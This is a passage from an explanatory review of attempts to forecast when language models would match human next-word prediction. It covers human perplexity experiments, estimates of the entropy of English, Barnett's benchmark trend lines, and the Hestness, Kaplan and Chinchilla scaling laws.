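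In their abstract, Shen and colleagues also forecast that language models need "about 10 to 20 more years of research" to reach human performance, which means 2027 to 2037, counting from 2017. They give no calculation to support this. Their graphs mark the year researchers first used each type of model, but they fit no trend over time. They do mention that the record on this benchmark had recently fallen from 51 to 30. Two more improvements of the same proportion would bring it to about 10, below their target, but they don't estimate how long such an improvement takes.

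### GPT-3 at 20.5 and a human at 12

The figure of 12 became more widely known after OpenAI published GPT-3. According to *Numenta Research Meeting* (2020), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk on the model to the company Numenta on 1 July 2020. One of his slides listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. The comparison made it look as though another improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would reach the human level.

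The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the numbers came from different tests. The two models' scores were for the Penn Treebank, while the human figure was Shen and colleagues' estimate for the One Billion Word Benchmark. OpenAI had not reported a GPT-3 score on that benchmark because of contamination. Branwen knew of no human score for the Penn Treebank to compare with the 20.5.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, agree that the corpora differ but consider this the smaller problem. GPT-2 scored 42.2 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, not much worse than its 35.8 on the Penn Treebank. If GPT-3's score changed in the same proportion, it would be about 24, and the chart would look much the same. They consider the extrapolation behind the human figure the fatal flaw, because no human predicted any words to produce it.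 Branwen's methodological objection is correct, but theirs is more serious, because the human score of 12 would still be an extrapolation even if one corpus had been used throughout.

Another human figure from the same period has a similar weakness. It is for LAMBADA, a test in which the solver supplies the last word of a passage. OpenAI reported a human perplexity of roughly 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3 when given no examples. Shlegeris and colleagues could find no source for the human figure and suspect it was an educated guess based on how the test was made. Its makers had kept only passages whose last word people could guess, so humans were bound to score well.

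### How well people predict the next word

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people and models on the same random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In their first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and saw the right answer after each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant.

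Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People may have trailed the models partly because they were unfamiliar with tokens. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, people came considerably closer to the models.

Accuracy counts only the first guess, so the team also tried to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but people can compare two of them. Suppose that the true next word is "dog", and that a player considers "cat" half as likely, "fish" a quarter as likely, and everything else impossible. The player's probability for "dog" must then be

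1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 57%.

The second experiment collected such comparisons from 54 people. Each round showed a passage and two candidates, the true next token and one generated by the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019. Players chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. The team used 1,640 answers to estimate human perplexity, and the estimate was higher than that model's perplexity.

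The estimate is rough because it covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore claim only that human perplexity is high, not that they know its value. Cover and King's betting results from 1978 also suggest that it is high. GPT-Neo-125M, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, has a perplexity of about 29 per token on a mixed collection of text. At 1.4 tokens a word, this is roughly 110 per word, close to what Cover and King's best players achieved on a different text.

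Other experiments give similar accuracies. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people guessed the words of a podcast. Their combined guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 experiment by Owens and colleagues, eight people guessed 26% of missing words correctly, even though they could also see the words after each gap. By Shen and colleagues' curve, a human-level model would get 40.5% of words right at the first guess, well above what people achieved in any of these tests.

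Guessing games may miss the quick, unconscious expectations people form while reading, but reading times provide evidence of them. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the probability a model assigns to each word with the time readers spend on it. For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but from about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse. Oh and Linzen (2025), who review this evidence in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that many words are more predictable to these larger models than to readers. Reading times do not yield a perplexity, but they support the ranking that the guessing games produced.

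Much of the models' advantage comes from memory. To predict the word after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", it helps to know that he was born in Tupelo. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training text. Models also have access to the whole preceding text. When a passage repeats, they assign its words probabilities close to one, whereas people forget the exact wording. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that Shlegeris and colleagues' result may partly reflect how much general knowledge a model can store.

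Models also differ from people in which words they predict, not only in how accurately they predict. When many people continue the same text, they supply a range of words. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced this range poorly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) builds on earlier findings that models diverge from the words people supply. A model can therefore predict text more accurately than people do and still fail to predict the words people would supply.

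In the 1990s the information theorist Kontoyiannis asked why humans were so much better than machines at predicting text. By 2019 a small model had apparently overtaken them. People could still write far more coherently than GPT-2, Shlegeris and colleagues explain, because a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in wording that no reader would care about. If human level means people's skill at guessing text, a forecaster in 2020 was already too late to predict it, though what that implies about understanding is a separate question.

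### The entropy of English has no single value

A target based on the text's entropy wouldn't depend on how well people play games, but it would depend on how much of the preceding text the reader knows. Shannon's figures of 0.6 and 1.3 apply to a reader who knows the previous 100 characters. He expected the entropy to fall further with whole paragraphs and chapters, and to vary more with the type of text.

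Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested this in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using four language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. A model's average prediction error is an upper bound on the entropy. On web text with 100 characters of context, the models' errors lay within Shannon's range. They kept falling slowly as context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Scheibner and colleagues note that this is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero in very long texts, although it does not prove it.

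The models were also much worse at predicting poetry than web pages or Wikipedia, and their error on poetry did seem to level off. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the texts themselves and how much from the models' training data.

Shannon's rough figure of 1 bit per character has held up well as an average. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language model's error of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, which is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. Small differences in this figure matter to forecasters because perplexity grows exponentially with it. At 5.5 characters per word, 0.9 bits per character gives a per-word perplexity of 31, and 1.2 bits gives 97. The 0.6 bits that the researcher Matthew Barnett later used as his main target gives about 10.

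## Drawing a line through past scores

The simplest way to forecast when models will reach a target, such as 0.6 bits per character, is to extend the trend in past scores over time. If the record falls by about the same amount every year, a forecaster can draw a straight line through past records and use the date when it crosses the target as the forecast. This method requires no figures for text or compute and no theory of why models improve. Forecasters have since used it on other measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

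### Shakirov's table of network sizes

An early forecast of this kind used network size, while later ones used dates. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, argued partly on the basis of perplexity that human-level AI was reasonably likely within 5 to 10 years. If a network writes something inconsistent with logic, grammar or common sense, it has given too much probability to a wrong word, so its perplexity can still fall. He concluded that a chatbot with low enough perplexity would probably tell coherent stories and answer sensibly.

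To judge how near this was, he compared networks by their number of hidden neurons, the units in their inner layers. On Wikipedia text, a network with 256 units had a perplexity of 38, and one with 1,024 had 27. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, networks with 512, 2,048 and 8,192 units had perplexities of 54, 44 and 30. The last figure comes from *Exploring the limits of language modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), which also reports 23.7 for an ensemble of networks whose predictions were combined.

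Shakirov predicted that the Wikipedia network would get below 20 with 4,096 units and below 15 with 8,192. An ensemble of the largest networks, trained on 10 billion words, might get "well below 10".

Shakirov's first prediction follows from his table. Quadrupling the number of units had cut perplexity by 29%, and another quadrupling with the same effect would lower it from 27 to about 19. At that rate, doubling the units once more gives 16, slightly above his figure. An ensemble that helped as much as the one on the One Billion Word Benchmark would bring this to 13. The rest of the fall would have to come from the larger corpus, since the Wikipedia text had only 1.5 billion words. But his comparison varies only the size of the network, so his boldest prediction, which depends on the larger corpus, has the least data to support it.

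It also lies below Shakirov's own estimate of the lower bound, 11.8, which he derived from Shannon's work a year before Shen and colleagues used the same figure. He explains that Shannon's formula gives 0.648 bits and that Shannon rounded it. The bound applies to a reader who knows the previous 100 characters, so a model that sees more of the preceding text might beat it, but Shakirov doesn't make that argument.

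Another of his tables lists a perplexity of 8, already under 10, for a chatbot trained on IT helpdesk conversations. The score was presumably this low because those conversations are repetitive. A low perplexity can come from predictable text as well as from a capable model.

Shakirov thought it quite probable that chatbots able to discuss things with common sense would appear within the year. None appeared in 2016, and the first widely used candidate, ChatGPT, was released in November 2022. Models reached perplexities near 10 sooner. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on wikitext 103*, a dated list of results on another set of Wikipedia articles, includes a score of 10.81 for Megatron-LM in September 2019. In the three years between that score and ChatGPT, developers learned to train models on instructions and on people's preferences. Better prediction did help, as Shakirov expected, but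 conversation was not "a mere consequence" of it.

### Barnett's eight lines

In 2021 Matthew Barnett plotted record language-modelling scores against date. He took the scores from Papers With Code, a site where researchers logged benchmark results, and used all eight language-modelling lists that had at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. He expressed the scores as entropy, fitted a straight line to each list, and calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character, a perplexity of about 10.

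He fitted each line in two ways. The first used one point per record, dated to its publication. The second used one point every two weeks, set to the record at the time.

| List | Kind of text | One point per record | One point per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| text8 | Wikipedia | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | June 2022 | October 2024 |
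| enwiki8 | Wikipedia | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | Wikipedia | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | News | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | News | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | News | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first method gives a median of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024, and the second gives a median of December 2024 and a mean of January 2026. Barnett concluded that a human-level language model would arrive in the mid-2020s, earlier than the 2027 to 2037 implied by Shen and colleagues.

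The second method usually gives later dates because it counts the time when the record didn't change. If a record stands for two years, the first method has no points in those years, while the second has about fifty at the same height, which flatten the line. For example, OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on enwiki8* lists GPT-2 first, with a score of 0.93 bits per character from February 2019. By September 2021 that record had stood for 31 months, yet the first method predicted that it would fall by a third in the next nine. The second method is better because a long wait for a new record is evidence about the pace of progress.

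Barnett listed many of the weaknesses himself. He had not estimated the entropy of each corpus, his data depended on what users had submitted, and he had applied linear regression "blindly". Many recent records came from models with extra training data, which he thought could plausibly count as cheating. He also said the result was not his considered view.

His defence was that it is easy to predict, without giving a reason, that a trend will slow, and harder to propose another model. This is a fair reply to a critic who simply finds the dates too early, but a weaker one to a critic who can give a reason for the slowdown and say roughly where it should begin.

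### Eight lists, fewer texts

The eight lists are less independent than they look. NLP-progress' *Language modeling* explains that enwiki8 is another name for the Hutter Prize text, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. Although these two lists use the same text, Barnett's first method dates them a week apart and the second dates them more than two years apart. The two Penn Treebank lists use the same newspaper articles, but models predict words in one and characters in the other, and the lists' dates differ by ten years.

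The first method gives dates between November 2021 and June 2022 for all five Wikipedia lists, and later dates for all three news lists. Because most of the lists come from Wikipedia, the median of June 2022 falls among the Wikipedia dates. Removing the character version of the Penn Treebank alone moves the mean from December 2024 to July 2023.

The lowest achievable score also differs between corpora. As NLP-progress notes, the One Billion Word Benchmark has its sentences in shuffled order, so a model cannot use the previous sentence to predict the next one. Even a perfect predictor would do worse on it than on continuous articles. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 was for ordinary prose, and there is little reason to think it is the right target for shuffled sentences.

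### A straight line has no floor

OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word* lists nine successive record perplexities on the word-level Penn Treebank, from 78.4 in September 2014 to GPT-3's 20.5 in May 2020. When the records are converted to bits, the best-fitting straight line through them falls by 0.35 bits per word each year. If extended, the line reaches a perplexity of about 10 in February 2024, close to Barnett's date of July 2024.

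The same line reaches zero bits in August 2033. At that point a model would predict every next word of the *Wall Street Journal* with certainty, and afterwards its error would be negative. Real scores have to level off before reaching zero. A straight line can still work for short forecasts well above the floor, where the curve has hardly begun to bend, but Barnett's target was an estimate of the floor itself, where a straight line is least reliable.

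Suppose the record is 0.93 bits per character, the true floor is 0.6, and the gap between them halves every three years. The record then comes within 0.05 bits of the floor after about eight years and within 0.01 after fifteen, but it never reaches 0.6. The forecast date on such a curve therefore depends almost entirely on how small a gap the forecaster treats as reaching the floor.

Barnett tried targets from 0.4 to 0.8 and found that the choice shifted each date by a few years at most. This offers little reassurance, because a straight line guarantees similar results. On the Penn Treebank line above, each drop of 0.1 bits per character takes 1.6 years, wherever on the line it falls. If the curve flattens at 0.7, scores will never reach a target of 0.6, though they will still reach 0.8.

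Barnett later accepted the point. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), he wrote that his trendline had "too easily hand-waved away some important details". He compared it with a scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the sort of alternative model he had challenged sceptics to produce. Under that law, some error remains however many parameters a model has and however many tokens it is trained on. He had treated that remaining error as human level, so reaching his target would take infinite compute under the law. His new method set the target slightly above the remaining error and estimated how much compute would reach it.

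### Which scores count as records

Record scores would fall over time even if models never improved, because each record is the best of a growing number of attempts. If every paper's score were a random draw from the same range, fifty papers would still produce four or five records on average, most of them early. Chance cannot explain the fall from 78.4 to 20.5 on Penn Treebank, so most of that trend must be real progress. But the effect makes progress in the first years of any list look faster than it was. Barnett's rule that a list needed a result from 2020 or later probably also made progress look faster, because it left out corpora that researchers had abandoned.

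Some records came from a change in how researchers test models. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, let a model keep adjusting its parameters during the test, using the text it had just processed. This helps because words and names tend to recur. The method set records on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2, text8 and the Hutter Prize text. On the Penn Treebank, it lowered one type of network's perplexity from 57.3 to 51.1.

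Extra training data matters more. The Penn Treebank supplies 929,000 words for training, and for years all competitors trained their models on only those. The last three records belong to GPT-2, GPT-3 and a version of Google's BERT, which were trained on far more text from other sources. Their scores measure how well a model trained on other text predicts old newspaper articles, while the earlier scores measure how much a model can learn from about a million words. Drawing one line through both sets of scores makes this change of task look like faster progress.

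How accurate a forecast of a benchmark record looks can depend on which results are eligible. Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019* (2019) asked users of that forecasting site to predict the year's lowest perplexity on the benchmark. Their median forecast was 39.6, and the official result was 50.1. The OpenCodePapers list has two lower scores from that year: 31.3 in April, by the BERT model with its extra data, and 44.9 in September, by a small network with dynamic evaluation. The official 50.1 matches the small network's score without dynamic evaluation. The forecast was too pessimistic if the record was 31.3, and too optimistic if it was 44.9 or 50.1, by about a fifth in the last case.

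The choice of records also moves the date. These are straight-line fits to the Penn Treebank list, all with the same target of about 10:

| Records included | Date the line reaches the target |
|---|---|
| The five from 2017 onwards | January 2023 |
| All nine, 2014 to 2020 | February 2024 |
| The six up to the end of 2018 | September 2027 |
| The eight set without extra training data | June 2031 |

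A forecaster working at the end of 2018 would have predicted 2027. Seventeen months later, after three new records, the same method applied to the same list gave a date more than three years earlier. Leaving out the models with extra data adds seven years. None of these choices is obviously wrong, yet the resulting dates for a single corpus span more than eight years. The list's dates are also uncertain. It gives August 2017 as the date of a score of 46.34, but the network that achieved this score uses a technique that the list dates to November. Such lists appear to record when a paper first came out, although authors sometimes add better scores in a later version.

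### What the scores did next

Barnett's earliest projected date was 11 November 2021, when models would reach the target on WikiText-103. On 8 December, a model called RETRO seemed to bear this out with a perplexity of 2.4, but that score is suspiciously low. At 5.5 characters a word, it is 0.23 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lower bound. RETRO looks up similar passages in a database of trillions of tokens as it reads, and copies of Wikipedia articles are all over the web, so it was probably finding parts of the test text. A year later, another model scored 10.6 on the same corpus, close to the target but hardly better than the 10.81 that Megatron-LM scored in 2019.

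Barnett argued that perplexity is nearly impossible to game, except by cheating that others could easily detect. RETRO's score is easy to recognize as odd, but an automatic fit to record scores would have included it without correction.

The top scores on the other Wikipedia lists have stopped improving. On OpenCodePapers, GPT-2 still leads the enwiki8 list with 0.93 and the *language modelling on text8* list with 0.98, a score that a small network equalled in May 2023. The first method projected that scores on both corpora would reach 0.6 by the middle of 2022.

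Progress has been slow on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose target dates of 2027 and 2029 are still ahead. Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on One Billion Word* lists a score of 20.25 from July 2021, and OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on one billion word* lists 20.09 from June 2024. The score was 23.7 in 2016, so it has fallen by about 0.03 bits per word a year. At that pace the record would reach 10 around 2060.

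People who expected slow progress came closer. In early 2021, Metaculus users predicted that the best WikiText-103 score for a model trained without extra data would be 15.5 by February 2023. The result was 14.8 (Metaculus, 2021).

Barnett (2021) also set up a direct test of his own forecast in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, which asked Metaculus users to predict the best word-level perplexity on the Penn Treebank by the end of 2024. Extending his trend lines to that date gave about 10. The 18 people who answered expected 19.9, only slightly better than GPT-3's 20.5, which is still the best score in the OpenCodePapers list. Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2025 without resolving it in favor of either forecast.

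Metaculus' *When will a language model be developed* (2021), a broader question opened on the same day, asked when a language model would produce approximately human-level output when tested. The median answer is 5 June 2024, but the question was still open in November 2025. As a guess about when chatbots would write fluently on most subjects, Barnett's mid-2020s looks reasonable and perhaps a little late. That is hard to credit to his method, because the scores on which the date depended mostly did not appear.

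The lines have been flat since 2020 partly because the large laboratories stopped reporting scores on these benchmarks. Neither the Penn Treebank list nor the WikiText-103 list has an entry for GPT-4 or any later flagship model, so the flat lines do not show that the best models stopped getting better at prediction. Contamination is one obstacle to newer scores, as it was for GPT-3.

Researchers still publish perplexities, often to check whether compressing an open model has damaged it. In June 2026, Wizwand's *language modeling*, an automatically compiled collection of results, listed a perplexity of 8.159 on the Penn Treebank, which would meet Barnett's target if it were measured per word. If it was measured per token, as is usual for such models, it is equivalent to about 19 per word, close to GPT-3's score. The collection also has a separate Penn Treebank entry, led by the 46.34 from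 2017, and lists a perplexity of exactly 1 on the web corpus C4, which would mean perfect prediction.

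## Forecasting from data and computing power instead of the calendar

A line through past records shows how fast scores changed, but not why. The record on the One Billion Word Benchmark fell because researchers enlarged their networks, collected more text and improved their methods, so the trend may break if any of these stops. A forecaster can instead relate prediction error to data and computing power, calculate how much of each the target requires, and estimate when a developer will have them. Laboratories can test the first step by experiment, but the last is still a forecast about money and machines.

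### A power law for words

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how prediction error changes with the amount of training text. They drew random samples from the One Billion Word Benchmark, ranging from 0.1% to 40% of it, each about twice the size of the one before. For each sample, they searched for the network size that best predicted held-out text. These experiments and similar ones on translation, images and speech took about 50 years of processor time in total.

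The error for words followed a power law,

error ≈ α × m^β,

where m is the number of training words, α is a constant, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. The team measured β at −0.0656, give or take 1%. Since 2^−0.066 is about 0.955, each doubling of the text removes some 4.5% of the error. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000 times as much text. Earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. With −0.5, four times the text would be enough.

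The power law describes only the middle of the curve. With too little data, a network does no better than guessing. In the image experiments, which had 1,000 kinds of object, this happened with fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind. With enough data, the curve levels off at an irreducible error, caused by unpredictability in the source and faults such as mislabelled examples. Hestness and colleagues reached that region only in toy problems, so they could measure the slope for real text but not where the curve levels off.

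The slope hardly depended on the network's design. LSTMs with two and four layers and a recurrent highway network, a rather different type, all had nearly the same exponent, although the deeper LSTM did about 1.5% worse. Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Because the exponent is so small, however, even a slight lowering is equivalent to training on much more text. If a new design has 5% less error at every corpus size, the old one needs 2.2 times as much text to match it.

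On samples of about 10% of the benchmark or more, the error drifted above the power law. The team suspected poor tuning, and adjusting the training settings usually closed much of the gap. The diagnosis was sensible, but a forecaster who always blames tuning could miss the point where the curve really begins to flatten.

### A hundred times the text

Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the law to calculate what it would take to reach ambitious targets. For words, they chose 2.48 nats, citing Shannon. This is a perplexity of 12, the same figure that Shen and colleagues had proposed as human level. The starting point was 3.37 nats, a perplexity of 29, reached with 768 million words of training text. With their value of 13.0 for α, the law reproduces it:

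13.0 × 768,000,000^−0.066 ≈ 3.37.

The factor by which the text must grow is

(3.37 / 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 104,

which they round to 100. That makes 77 billion words. The best network size grows more slowly than the text, as its 0.68th power, so the network has to be 100^0.68, or 23 times, larger. From about a billion parameters, this brings it to 23.8 billion.

Because the calculation raises a ratio to the 15th power, small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

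| Assumption | Growth in text needed |
|---|---|
| As projected, exponent −0.066 and target 2.48 nats | 104 times |
| Exponent −0.072 | 71 times |
| Exponent −0.060 | 166 times |
| Target 2.29 nats, from Shannon's published 0.6 bits per character | 355 times |
| Same error and slope at the start, but the curve levels off at 2.0 nats | about 640 times |

The 1% measured uncertainty in the exponent changes the answer by only about 5%. The target and the floor affect it more, and the experiments could not determine either. If the entropy of English were 1.1 bits per character, Mahoney's highest likely value, the target would be about 4.2 nats, and models would already have passed it.

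The same paper's projection for models that predict characters raises another doubt. Its target was 0.70 bits per character, also from Shannon and about as demanding as the target for words. Reaching it would take 971 times the text and a network of 146 billion parameters. Predicting characters instead of words would thus take nearly ten times as much text from the same source.

A single pass through the 77 billion words would take 84 years on one accelerator, a processor suited to neural networks. The paper also describes a way to do it in about a week on 2,048 accelerators. Even if the work were divided among them with no lost time, it would take 15 days, so the plan also needs a faster network design. Hestness and colleagues first changed the network so that a pass on one accelerator took 11.7 times less time, or 2,707 days. Allowing more realistically for moving data in and out of memory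 raised this to about 4,700 days. They then planned 512 copies of the network, each spread over four accelerators because it was too large for the memory of one. This reduced the pass to 7.2 days, though the accelerators would do useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their top speed.

### A requirement without a date

OpenAI published GPT-3 the following year. It had 175 billion parameters, over seven times the projected size, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 214 billion words, nearly three times the projected amount. One accelerator running for 84 years at the speed Hestness and colleagues assumed would perform about 3.4 × 10²² operations, and training GPT-3 took nine times as many.

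The 2019 projection gave the requirement for a score but did not estimate when someone would meet it, so it did not imply that this would happen in 2020. A forecaster who extended the growth of public corpora, from the Penn Treebank's million words in 1993 to 0.8 billion in 2013, would have expected 77 billion words in about 2027. Yet Google had already trained on 100 billion words of news in 2017. A forecaster could therefore derive dates a decade apart from the same requirement, depending on whose text and budget they considered.

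GPT-3 did not confirm that the inputs were enough to reach the score, either. OpenAI published no GPT-3 score on the One Billion Word Benchmark, and the benchmark's record is still well above 12. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages, whereas the law relates the amount of news text used in training to scores on news text. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing a model on a different kind of text adds a roughly constant amount to its error. The projection may have been sound for a network trained on 77 billion words of news, but no one has published a score that would test it.

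### How one requirement became 2027 and 2038

To get a date, a forecaster must add an assumption about the growth of inputs. Gwern Branwen did this in 2020, in the discussion where he had criticised Omohundro's comparison of GPT-3 with humans. He started from OpenAI's fitted curve for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives,

error = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

where the error is in nats per token and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73. Branwen assumed that a human would have about half that error, 0.86, and solved

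2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86,

which gives x ≈ 2.2 million. Human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

Branwen's first date assumed that the compute of the largest projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months, a trend OpenAI had reported. He counted 22 doublings and arrived at 2027, which he considered a little unlikely. A 2.2-million-fold increase takes 21.1 doublings, or 72 months at that pace, so counting from mid-2020, the date should have been mid-2026.

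For the second date, he assumed that GPT-3 had cost $5 million and that the cost of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. A model with 2.2 million times the compute would have cost $11 trillion in early 2020. Getting this down to $1 billion takes 13.4 halvings, or 17.9 years, which leads to the start of 2038. His own figure was also 2038. The result depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget for the training run | Halvings needed | Date |
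|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 16.7 | 2042 |
| $1 billion | 13.4 | 2038 |
| $10 billion | 10.1 | 2033 |
| $100 billion | 6.8 | 2029 |

The two methods give dates more than a decade apart because one assumes spending grows and the other assumes it stays fixed. By the second method's figures, reaching the target in mid-2026 would have cost about $400 billion.

The 16-month halving time also needs correcting. Branwen took it from Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI and treated it as covering both better methods and cheaper hardware, but they had measured only how quickly better methods reduced the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. If hardware prices also halved every 30 months, for example, the cost of training would halve every 10.4 months, and a billion-dollar run would reach the target in late 2031.

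The target is less well supported than either growth assumption. Branwen inferred from LAMBADA, the last-word test, that humans had half of GPT-3's error, and he applied this ratio to general web text. Nobody has found the source of LAMBADA's human score. Error also fell much faster on LAMBADA than on general text, halving from 2.15 nats with GPT-2 to 1.10 with GPT-3. Branwen wrote elsewhere that general error had halved too, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. The first is 2.3 in nats, so general error had fallen by only a quarter, and halving it from there was a much larger step than it seemed.

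### Scaling laws with and without a floor

The curve that Branwen extended is one of a family of formulas called scaling laws. In the version by Kaplan and colleagues, error falls as the 0.076th power of parameters, the 0.095th power of training tokens, or the 0.050th power of compute when the other inputs are plentiful, and none of the formulas sets a minimum error above zero. With the compute exponent of 0.050, doubling the compute reduces the error by 3.4%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

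Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their formulas must fail. As compute grows, the predicted error eventually drops below what the recommended amount of text would allow. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in compute. They conjectured that this level of error might be roughly the entropy of language per token. GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, was near the crossing, while Branwen's target required 800,000 times the compute at the crossing. Branwen knew of the crossing and called even his slow rate of improvement a best case.

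Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data, and should correspond to the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens. This form suits a forecaster better because it separates the error developers can reduce from the error they can't.

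The published constants were wrong, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the points in one of the original paper's charts. The team included Barnett, who had drawn the eight trend lines in 2021. The original formula fitted the recovered results poorly. The original paper had rounded its constants too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The published error margins were also implausibly narrow, since margins that small would have required some 600,000 training runs.

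The repaired formula has a floor of 1.82 nats per token instead of 1.69, a difference that can determine whether a forecast has a date at all. For a target of 1.75 nats, the original constants give a minimum of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, nine times the estimate for Grok 4, while under the corrected constants no amount of compute is enough. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so it is probably above 1.75, but that error is too large to tell whether a target of 1.80 could be reached.

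Applying the corrected formula to three well-known models shows that little of the error is left to remove. The results are only a rough guide, because the developers used different texts and tokenizers, and all three models are larger than any used to fit the formula.

| Part of the error, in nats per token | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
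| From limited parameters | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| From limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 2.01 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Llama 3.1 took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. In the table, total error falls by only 6% between the two models, but the excess above the floor falls by 60%. A forecaster who projects total error will therefore see much slower progress than one who projects the excess, even though both use the same models. Halving the excess takes about 50 times as much compute if a developer divides it well between parameters and text. The formula without a floor predicts a 21% fall in total error from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1.

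### How the scaling laws changed the forecast for text

The two laws also differ on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens, which affects estimates of when library-scale training would happen. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and which developers reduce as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule of reductions for every model. Halfway through such a schedule, a model performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training runs looked less effective than they were.

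DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ratio as a calibration based on actual training runs, since it does not follow neatly from the fitted constants. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20.

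If a forecaster in 2020 had known how much compute Meta would use for Llama 3.1 in 2024, the older rule, starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would have predicted a training run of 1.1 trillion tokens. The 20-to-1 rule predicts 11 trillion, and Meta used over 15 trillion. The older rule also predicts that a run would need 15 times the compute of Grok 4 to reach the strict library milestone, the 4.6 trillion tokens in all of Harvard's volumes, but Google's Gemma passed it in February 2024.

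Developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens amount to over 1,600 per active parameter in its largest version. A small model trained on extra text costs more to train than a larger one of the same quality, but it is cheaper to run, and a popular model answers many requests. A forecast of corpus size therefore depends on what developers expect to spend on running their models, which neither scaling law covers.

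### Why error might follow a power law

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the power-law exponent for training text from two properties of the text itself. This matters for forecasting because there is little reason to trust a power law far outside the data if it is only a convenient curve.

One is how quickly words stop being related as the distance between them grows. The strength of the relation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β, where β is now a positive number. A corpus of P tokens also contains chance patterns, whose strength is about P^−1/2. A network can learn to use a token n places back only if the real relation stands out from chance, which is possible up to a distance

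n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

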